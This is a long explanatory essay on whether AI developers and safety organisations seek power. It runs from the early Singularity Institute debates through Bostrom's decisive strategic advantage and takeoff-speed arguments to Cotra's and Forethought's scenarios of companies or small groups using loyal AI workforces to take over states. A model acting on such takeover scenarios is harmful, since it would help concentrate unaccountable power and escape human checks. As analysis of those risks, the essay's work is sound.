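# Are the Organisations Building and Warning About Advanced AI Seeking Power, and Who Should Control It?

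## What is the suspicion, and where did it come from?

Since about 2000, a handful of organisations have set out to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly everything, to make sure that such an AI does no harm when somebody else builds it, or both. From early on, critics have suspected them of wanting the power that such an AI would bring. They suspect both AI companies (the firms that train the most capable AI models) and AI safety groups (the research, funding and campaign bodies that say they aim to reduce the dangers of advanced AI).

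The argument has its own vocabulary. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. The expected route to it is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement by doing AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught AI theorist at the centre of the early disputes, credits that phrase to the statistician I. J. Good. The Singularity is the supposed point after which machine intelligence improves itself faster than humans can follow. The word has picked up so many other meanings that Yudkowsky now tells readers to forget it, but the oldest of these organisations was named after it.

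### The organisations

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They wanted to bring about the Singularity. When the Institute obtained tax-exempt status as an American charity, Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" it. Its research then covered seed AI (AI designed to understand and rewrite itself) and Friendly AI (goal designs that would keep such a system benevolent). An early mission statement included a sentence about speeding up the Singularity so that people could enjoy the benefits sooner. The Institute later told an enquirer that the sentence was out of date, and by then its staff wrote mostly about the danger. In early 2013 it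 renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The companies came later. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they worried about who would otherwise build advanced AI first. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023.

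Funders and campaign groups formed around them. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work and now called Coefficient Giving, began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported the Singularity Institute and then many other groups. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, organises open letters and lobbies for regulation. PauseAI, founded in 2023, holds protests calling for a halt to the training of more powerful models.

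The suspicion took shape around the Singularity Institute, before any of the companies existed. The Institute, a small private charity with no public mandate, proposed to build a self-improving AI, and its staff openly argued that such an AI could become so much more powerful than humans that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals. Two of them, Muehlhauser and Helm, later summarised the argument, which they meant as a warning about AI with the wrong goals. But an outsider could also conclude that if the AI wanted what its builders chose, nobody could stop the builders either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead that large a decisive strategic advantage.

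### Hibbard's objection

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the Institute's first design for a benevolent goal system. He expected any regulation Congress passed to be unworkable. He also thought it unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get Friendliness right.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought this was badly wrong. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. He accepted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many of them would mean well. But he argued that the dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, which only wealthy organisations own. Those organisations would read the research, buy it or hire the researchers, and a government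 might seize it. The owner would then choose the AI's values, which would be profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development. Even his technical complaints were mostly about the owner's power. The Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so whoever paid for the AI could define them to suit their own interests.

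In most of the critique, Hibbard accuses the Institute of naivety and others of greed. He raises the suspicion about the Institute itself in a note below the critique, where he looks back on the debate that followed. He saw in the Institute's supporters a contempt for the democratic process that reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and he wrote that such movements always bring misery when they gain power. He did not claim that they were lying about their aims.

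"There is nothing to fight over," Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it a set that represented humankind, and that finding a fair procedure was the easy part. He described a struggle over whose values to install as a struggle over "who gets to commit suicide", because anyone who lacked that knowledge would get an AI that did something they never intended, and everyone would die.

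A builder who could be fair might still choose not to be. Yudkowsky expected fairness because he found it hard to believe that anyone capable of mastering the art would use it for something "so small and mean". When Hibbard worried that rich organisations would buy the research, Yudkowsky answered that the Institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price. That may have been true, but the assurance came from the person whose trustworthiness was in question.

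He was clearer than most about what his confidence depended on. He listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, including that everyone's AI would improve at roughly the same rate, that there would be no "first" AI, and that officials could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. He conceded that if AI did not improve itself rapidly, he might dismiss the whole matter as ordinary politics. So a good part of the quarrel was about how AI would develop. Hibbard was right about the computers, because the most capable models now run on machines that cost billions and that large companies own or rent. But that does not settle whether one builder can pull far ahead of the rest.

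Hibbard had drafted a rule under which AIs would learn to promote human happiness as they recognised it in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI could satisfy the rule with vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and that a legislature could not see the mistake. He wrote that democracy had "known bugs", which would be fatal in this case. In his answer of 30 May 2003, Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to choose between trusting their elected representatives and trusting the Institute. Yudkowsky's point about legislatures and technical error is a good reason to take expert advice, but it does not establish that this particular group of experts should decide.

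### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004) gave a fuller answer the next year in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that a superintelligence should start from what humankind would want on reflection, rather than from its programmers' orders or a fixed list of moral rules. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

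The AI would try to do the same for everyone, on much harder questions. It would model people's minds in enough detail to estimate what they would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would judge how far to trust each estimate by its spread (how unpredictable the answer is), muddle (how much the answer contradicts itself) and distance (how hard the answer would be to explain to the person today). The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the system was meant to fail visibly and safely.

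Yudkowsky revised some of these rules before he had finished writing, but he kept the idea of an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for working out what should replace it. Humanity's extrapolated wish might be for a different AI, a constitution, or no such system at all.

Two of his stated aims concern power: to avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind, and to avoid giving people now alive a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. Suppose, he wrote, that a man named Dennis thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Nobody else would advise the programmers to listen to Dennis, and nobody who makes the same claim for himself can expect them to listen either. He also imagined advising al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them to distrust their present convictions and include everyone in the extrapolation,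 so he thought he should do the same. On this view, programmers who wrote even a bill of rights into the initial dynamic would be taking over the world.

This is a serious attempt at fairness, and it gives a rival who doubts his own wisdom some reason to accept the procedure, but it gives Dennis none. Yudkowsky knew that. He set aside the careless projects and those run by people who simply wanted to take over, and asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He said he didn't know.

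It also leaves the programmers in charge until they give up control. They choose the starting procedure, and he granted that different starting points might lead to different end points. He forbade them to steer the system once it was running but allowed them to switch it off, if necessary by a vote of the programming team. If they disliked the result, they could try another version, perhaps three in all, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He did not say who would choose the programmers or what would stop them from breaking these rules. The rules are duties of professional ethics, which the programmers would have to enforce on themselves. When asked whether an AI like this would be a solution imposed from outside humanity, he told the questioner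 to assign the moral responsibility to the Institute and its donors.

A rule in the same paper shows how odd the position was. Subscribers to SL4, the mailing list where much of this took place, could speculate about the procedure's outcome only if they donated to the Institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. They could still point out problems for free. Yudkowsky called the rule an experiment and meant it to stop people from wasting time, but it was unlikely to reassure a critic already worried about democracy.

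Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called the new version an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words, but he still had objections. The only plan he could find in it was for the Institute to build AI before anyone else, and he doubted that it could outrun Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project. He cited the case of George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whose encryption work the government had tried to suppress after he filed for a patent in 1977. After such a takeover, a fair procedure would offer no protection, because the people running it would not be the people who wrote it.

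### The argument turns to competence

By 2010, some of the readers and donors that the Institute had gained through LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, were asking what its claims were based on. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a 2010 post that drew more than 500 comments, compared the reasoning to a castle in the air because it was internally consistent but based estimates on other estimates, with no peer review and no data that an outsider could check. The post also asked why well-known thinkers such as Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Marvin Minsky were not alarmed. One donor, who had covered more than 3% of the Institute's operating costs that year, replied that it would very likely fail but that nobody else was trying. Yudkowsky replied that the questioner had not read enough to judge, and that scientists gain no prestige from reviewing long arguments by outsiders.

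That October, an AI researcher whose work the Institute had once funded made a similar complaint in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). Goertzel had looked for a clear argument that advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably destroy humanity, found none, and had to assemble it himself. He then rejected its premises. Both critics thought the Institute might be mistaken and was asking for belief and money on too little evidence, but neither accused anyone of wanting to rule.

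The most thorough critique came in 2012 from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell. Readers had asked him to assess the Institute as a charity. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, declined to recommend it, with three objections to its argument:

- An AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's ablest people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90%.
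- The Institute ignored the difference between an agent, which carries out the best action it finds, and a tool such as Google Maps, which displays the best option and leaves the choice to the user.
- Its picture of the future depended on many specific assumptions. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out irrelevant or meaningless.

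He also said the organisation had few impressive endorsements, avoided tests it might fail, and claimed to be unusually rational without showing results. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget.

Karnofsky's critique of the Institute is hardly about power. Some people had told him that programmers would build agents to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. He replied that people that greedy would ignore Friendliness theory anyway, and that the remedy was security. Those programmers were hypothetical third parties. He wrote that he liked the sincere wish of the Institute's own people to help the world. He even counted their lack of wealth and power against them, because he took both to be among the better signs of good judgement. His first objection does describe a few people releasing an all-powerful machine, relying on their own confidence.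 Hibbard would have called this a political outrage, but Karnofsky objected that they would probably get it wrong.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012), the Institute's executive director, agreed that the organisation had been badly run and that its arguments were often vague, and said it should probably fold if someone launched a more effective group. But he defended its mission, arguing that a Friendly superintelligence could prevent every other catastrophe and might secure a good future for billions of years. While listing the reasons why Friendly AI is hard, he asked what would happen if no human were altruistic enough to build it in preference to an AI that would make its builder "king of the universe". Here the head of the organisation under suspicion was himself stating the suspicion in its plainest form. He replied to the whole list of difficulties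 that not trying would be worse.

### Three charges

These disputes contain three separate charges, and people who hear one often take it for another.

One suspicion is that the leaders want power for themselves. The early record offers little support for it. Hibbard's complaint was that the Institute held ordinary people in contempt, and Karnofsky, who disagreed with the Institute about nearly everything, credited its people with good intentions. If Yudkowsky's promise not to be "a jerk" answers any suspicion, it is this one. Still, the Institute's leaders never held that power, so nobody has seen what they would have done with it.

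Another is that organisations gather power whatever they want it for. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this structural power-seeking. A group that sincerely believes the first superintelligence will decide everything has good reason to want money, talent and influence, and to want to build it first or at least choose who does. Hibbard read the 2004 plan this way, so evidence that the people who wrote it were kind and honest would not have changed his reading.

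The last is that the technology itself leads to power concentration, a shift of control over others into very few hands with no effective check on them, whoever builds it. This was most of what Hibbard argued in 2003, and he had corporations and governments in mind more than the Institute. Yudkowsky largely agreed about the size of the power. His proposal assumes a machine strong enough to change the rules that everyone lives under, and he told one questioner that either humanity or the programmers would determine the outcome. If that is right, replacing the leaders with better people would not solve the problem. They might use the power well, but they would still lack legitimacy, the right to hold it.

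## Would the first to build transformative AI gain a decisive advantage?

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about who should control a superintelligence, and neither doubted that control would be valuable. How valuable depends on whether rivals can catch up. If other companies and states can match the first builder's AI within a few months and then keep pace, the first builder is one rich company among several, still restrained by competitors, customers and laws. Nothing outside the project restrains it if they can never catch up.

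Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A company could become the richest in history, or control one government, and still not have such an advantage. The term also refers only to the ability to dominate, which its holder could choose not to use.

### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom made the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Katja Grace summarised the relevant chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014).

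A decisive advantage begins with a lead in time. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country followed the first after 49 months with the atomic bomb, 60 months with missiles carrying several warheads, and one month with human spaceflight. He concluded that a lead of a few months to a few years is normal for projects of this kind, even when the follower has spies.

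The AI then starts to do AI research. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, nearly all the effort comes from people. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more than its builders and the rest of the world together, and from then on each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. In another illustration, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. After the crossover, a system that had been doubling in capability every 18 months doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom admitted that nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves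 around the human level.

This speed-up turns a short lead into a wide gap in capability. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before the next. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom also expected copying to get harder as the gap widens, because the leader's newest methods may depend on earlier ones that the follower never mastered. Competitors also can't learn an AI system's methods by hiring its disgruntled employees, since it has none.

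The leader can then disable the other projects and form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and that a good one could end arms races that independent powers may be unable to stop. But people could not emigrate from a bad singleton, as they can from a bad state, and it would have no neighbours to intervene or overtake it. With good enough surveillance, it might last for ever.

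A leader might not want to use its advantage to the full. The nearest precedent Bostrom gives is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Some people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured threatening or launching a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused. Bostrom concluded that human organisations have many reasons to hold back, including risk aversion, moral rules and confusion, and that an AI with the same advantage might have none of them.

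Whether the first project gains a decisive advantage depends on speed. Bostrom thought that if going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes days or weeks, only one project will be doing it at a time, but that if it takes decades, several will get there together. *The polarity problem draft* argues, as a first pass, that what matters is how quickly the first system gains power compared with the time until the second one appears.

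### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky, took the other side in a debate with him in the second half of 2008. Hanson held that progress comes from a great many innovations, most of them small, and that competitors soon copy them. On this view, a single team would have no realistic chance of outpacing everyone else combined.

Yudkowsky thought this might describe the past but would stop being true. He argued that people have improved their tools and their methods of reasoning but have never rewritten their own brains, while an AI that understood its own code could rewrite that code. He expected such an AI to think millions of times faster than people, invent self-replicating molecular factories, and have no need to cooperate with a large society of equals.

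Hanson answered that if changes to the machinery of thought drive progress, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with such changes, and he could not find that pattern in history. He thought farming came from a slow accumulation of know-how about plants and animals. Writing appeared at roughly the same time, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers. Industry probably grew out of networks of specialists, which needed an economy of a certain size. He added that a machine that could rewrite itself might lack the wisdom to do it usefully. Yudkowsky replied that he had not considered farming when thinking of major innovations, and that he had not thought to derive such predictions from his view. He may still have been right about the future, but he gave outsiders little they could check.

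Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, on whether those who move first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) that Yudkowsky led the audience vote 45 to 40 before the debate and lost it 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an architectural innovation powerful enough to let it go from tiny to dominating the world within a few weeks.

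The AI researcher Paul Christiano quantified a similar argument in a guest note for Grace's reading group. He wrote that a small group with better technology usually sells or leases it, because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it, and bigger groups then overtake the small one. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. AI companies have much bigger budgets now, and by the same calculation a company that spends $100 billion would need a hundredfold increase. That is still an enormous jump, but it is less implausible for a company whose researchers are programs that it can copy.

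The evidence so far supports Hanson's view on copying, since the leading models come from several companies that use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. But he expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, detailed copies of human brains, and AI has not developed that way. His argument also fits companies better than states. One reader of his 2011 account objected that governments keep secrets longer, and that a delay like the four years between the American and Soviet bombs would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion.

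### Could a gradual speed-up be enough?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, conceded most of the argument to Hanson's side by assuming that AI would arrive like the Industrial Revolution, spread over many projects, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could take over the world if it chose to.

He argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would probably have beaten the entire world. He concluded that a lead of about 30 years would have been enough for a decisive advantage in the industrial era, and that if everything runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

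A project could get such a lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, by keeping its own discoveries private while using everyone else's published ones. Kokotajlo thought a company could manage this for several years, because investors would cover its losses and because leaks and spying would not become 10 or 100 times faster just because research did. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

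He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, as published research pushes every project, the distance grows only a little and the delay shrinks dramatically. For a project that produces only a small part of the progress it uses, keeping a three-year lead through the whole speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

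That correction removes most of the 2019 argument's force if many projects share the work. Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of months can be decisive once progress is fast enough, and that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably gain such a lead.

Gradual progress can also be very quick. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast in which Tom Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

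### What a three-month lead would be worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship a score of 167.

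The gap between two companies is the pace of progress multiplied by the lead in time, if both follow the same path.

| | Current pace | Ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Index points gained per year | 15 | 150 |
| Value of a three-month lead | about 4 points | about 37 points |

GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are 41 points apart, and the industry took three and a half years to make that much progress. If progress were ten times faster than it is now, a company three months ahead would lead its closest competitor by nearly as much.

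This holds only if each company speeds up when its own AI becomes good enough, so that the follower speeds up three months after the leader. If both speed up on the same day, because the method is public or because both can buy the same model, the follower is still 4 points behind, but at the new pace it covers that distance in about nine days. Kokotajlo's correction is about this difference between a 37-point lead and a nine-day lead.

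Even in the version that favours the leader, the follower reaches every level three months after the leader. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader therefore has to do something in those three months that a competitor at the same level cannot undo afterwards.

Index points also do not measure power. If one company had GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and everyone else still had GPT-4, that company would write software much faster than its competitors. It would probably make a great deal of money, and it could find security holes that they could not. It is much less clear that it could defeat an army. The next 37 points might matter more than the last 37, because AI would surpass the best humans in more fields, but the index does not show whether this is so.

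### How far ahead is anyone now?

Public evidence suggests that the leading AI company is not far ahead of its closest rivals. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, estimates that the gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed within a few months for roughly the past two years.

The order among them also changes quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve completely, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July 2026. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the standard setup. The ARC Prize Foundation reports these scores in *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the firm Artificial Analysis's own index, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 points on 7 September 2026, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By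 the end of the month, the firm's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* showed that newer Anthropic model in the lead with 58.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are some way behind the leading models. Xiaomi claims 46.3 points on the same index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). That is about 7 points below the best models of early September and 12 below Opus 5.5. A leader cannot stop rivals who have enough chips from at least matching the best open-weight model, because they can download and run it themselves.

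These comparisons leave out models that a company keeps to itself, so a company that hoarded its discoveries, as Kokotajlo imagined, would look weaker than it was. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI announced in October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released.

Most of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also measures a share of work, not a gain in speed. In an outside test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude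 Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Epoch's index has not accelerated sharply either. In September 2026, Epoch put the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024, so no public evidence suggests the tenfold pace in the worked example. The companies are trying to reach that pace, and they still could.

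### Chips, factories and weapons

A tenfold speed-up in research would need a lot of computing power. AI researchers learn by running experiments, and an experiment needs as much computing power whether a person or an AI designed it. Bostrom noted that a successful project could quickly buy time on existing computers, but that building new chip factories normally takes years, unless superintelligence has already transformed manufacturing. AI companies depend on a few outside manufacturers for their most advanced chips.

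Access to chips could also widen a lead or shift it to a competitor. The commentary *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if AI can do most jobs, economic power will depend largely on how much AI one can run. A company with a slightly worse model but five times as many processors might then be stronger than its rival.

One reader of Grace's summary suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by attacking Soviet cities at once and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle the question, but it shows how hard it can be to turn sole possession of a new weapon into victory while one has only a few. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated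 the world this way, a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard.

Christiano made a similar point about AI. War takes heavy investment in people and equipment, and he thought a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to succeed in seizing other people's.

Some attacks need hardly any factories, though. A cyberattack needs computers, and Cotra points out that AI systems can already discover a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software. The commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy* names two other routes to military dominance, advanced drone swarms and new electromagnetic weapons, but both have to be manufactured. In three months a leader could perhaps seriously damage its rivals' networks and data centres. Equipping an army in that time looks much harder. Kokotajlo imagined a company gaining control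 of the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than through open war.

### Theft and sabotage

A rival that cannot catch up by research can try to steal the model. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at the major AI companies had told him "we're probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already". This is second-hand, and assuming the worst is part of a security expert's job. But Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* raises the same worry. It argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American labs drastically improve their security.

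Theft should shorten a lead in AI more than it did in the nuclear race. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and, as Kokotajlo notes, still needed four more years to make its first bomb. It had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. A trained model is a file, so a thief with enough suitable processors would have the finished product. But at ten times the current pace, the stolen copy would be 37 points out of date after three months unless the thief could also keep up the research.

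Rivals can also try to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a great power would sabotage another's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, with cyberattacks on the training of the model or, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. Since every power can expect this from the others, each has a reason not to seek the monopoly. The three call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Bostrom had already written in 2014 that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it.

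The threat of sabotage is believable because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. But the rival has to notice the breakthrough in time, and satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show when the AI inside takes over most of the research. Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies might miss an intelligence explosion, or that politicians might ignore their warnings. Within a three-month window, a government would have to detect the breakthrough, believe it, and decide to attack facilities in a country that may have nuclear weapons. The prospect of sabotage also gives the leader a reason to hurry and to hide its progress, which would make the breakthrough harder to detect.

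### Cotra's case

Cotra has set out how a company could nevertheless outgrow every defence. She begins by arguing that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on it to find and patch security holes fast enough. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that AI commits at great speed and volume. Eventually every country's armed forces would depend on it to hold off everyone else's.

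This arrangement is tolerable, at least as far as the companies are concerned, while several of them offer AI of about the same quality. But if AI enormously accelerates AI research, the few months that now separate the companies will mean a much larger difference in capability. Cotra sees "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead around the time AI matches human AI researchers will quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Nobody would then have an independent system good enough to check it, and she writes that "we might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude."

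She describes two ways the company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces while training it to obey the company, and so control the state from within. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use a large number of superintelligent AI workers to develop weapons that would threaten the American military. Bottlenecks in chips and factories are a serious obstacle to the second plan, because a secret weapons programme needs materials, suppliers and buildings, and some of those suppliers would notice. They are much less of an obstacle to the first, because the government already owns the weapons, and the company would not need to match the strength of nations if its software ran a powerful nation's forces.

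Cotra says that the argument depends on how fast AI improves. It also assumes, though she does not discuss this, that the leader stays the same amount of calendar time ahead when progress accelerates. Kokotajlo found that the lead shrinks when most of the acceleration comes from sources that everyone shares. One of Cotra's two proposed remedies, a rule that companies must sell any model they use internally, would make more of the acceleration shared, because competitors could then use the leader's best AI for their own research.

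Cotra doubts that anyone could keep several companies precisely level to prevent one from gaining a decisive advantage, and she warns that a tighter race leaves the companies less time to make sure they can control their AI.

One reader of her essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully take over the AI companies before any of them could overpower it. Bostrom expected any government that saw an intelligence explosion coming to do the same. A government that took over a company would have that company's lead as well as an army, an industrial base and an intelligence service. Christiano doubted that a company could pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage, but he told Kokotajlo that it "wouldn't be crazy" to expect a major world power to do so.

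## Could a few people use advanced AI to take power, and what would stop them?

Having much better AI than everyone else would not by itself put a person in charge of a country. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to hold the capital, officials to carry out orders, and taxpayers to fund both, and any of them can refuse. If AI did their work, a small group could seize power without their agreement.

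### Why rulers have needed people

Dean Ball (2026), who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, made this argument in September in the essay that launched the team's blog. He wrote that the views were his own. He argued that political and military power has always rested on labour. A state's monopoly on force required soldiers, police and a vast bureaucracy, all funded by taxes on people's wages and production, so a great many people had to be willing to cooperate. Ball thinks that autonomous systems may soon let states use force without willing soldiers or police, that governments could draw their revenue from data centres, and that software could run much of the bureaucracy. Such a government would have little reason to bargain with its population.

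Ball takes the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who doubted that written limits on power would hold by themselves. A constitution stops a president only if judges, officers and civil servants refuse to go along when he ignores it. Ball warns that people could keep the vote and the constitution and still lose their say in government.

Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a ruler depends on an inner circle as well as on the population. Generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials can remove a head of state, and a board can remove a chief executive. Ordinary people have leverage because the economy needs their work and the army needs their service. AI could replace both groups. Stead and Hobbs add that regimes have often changed because the leader died or people's values shifted, but that AI systems with a ruler's values built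 into them might carry on despite either change.

The nearest historical evidence is the "resource curse". Governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded by AI profits. But the comparison is incomplete, because the rulers of oil states still need soldiers and police, who can turn against them, and AI might remove that need.

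The power to refuse has also never been enough to give everyone a say. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's article for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Hadshar worries that AI could make power far more concentrated than it is in today's dictatorships, where the dictator still needs other people's support.

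### Three ways AI could remove the check

Hadshar examined this danger with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, the research organisation where she works. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by relying on AI where earlier plotters needed human supporters. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, which nobody had when they wrote in April 2025. They estimate that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of such an AI, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

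Leaders have to win and keep the loyalty of human soldiers, but a developer could train an AI workforce to be loyal to the person at the top and copy it as often as needed. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure for government and military AI to follow the law. But even leaders who aren't considering a coup like obedient subordinates, and because leaders have legitimate authority, it is hard to specify when an AI should stop obeying them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority.

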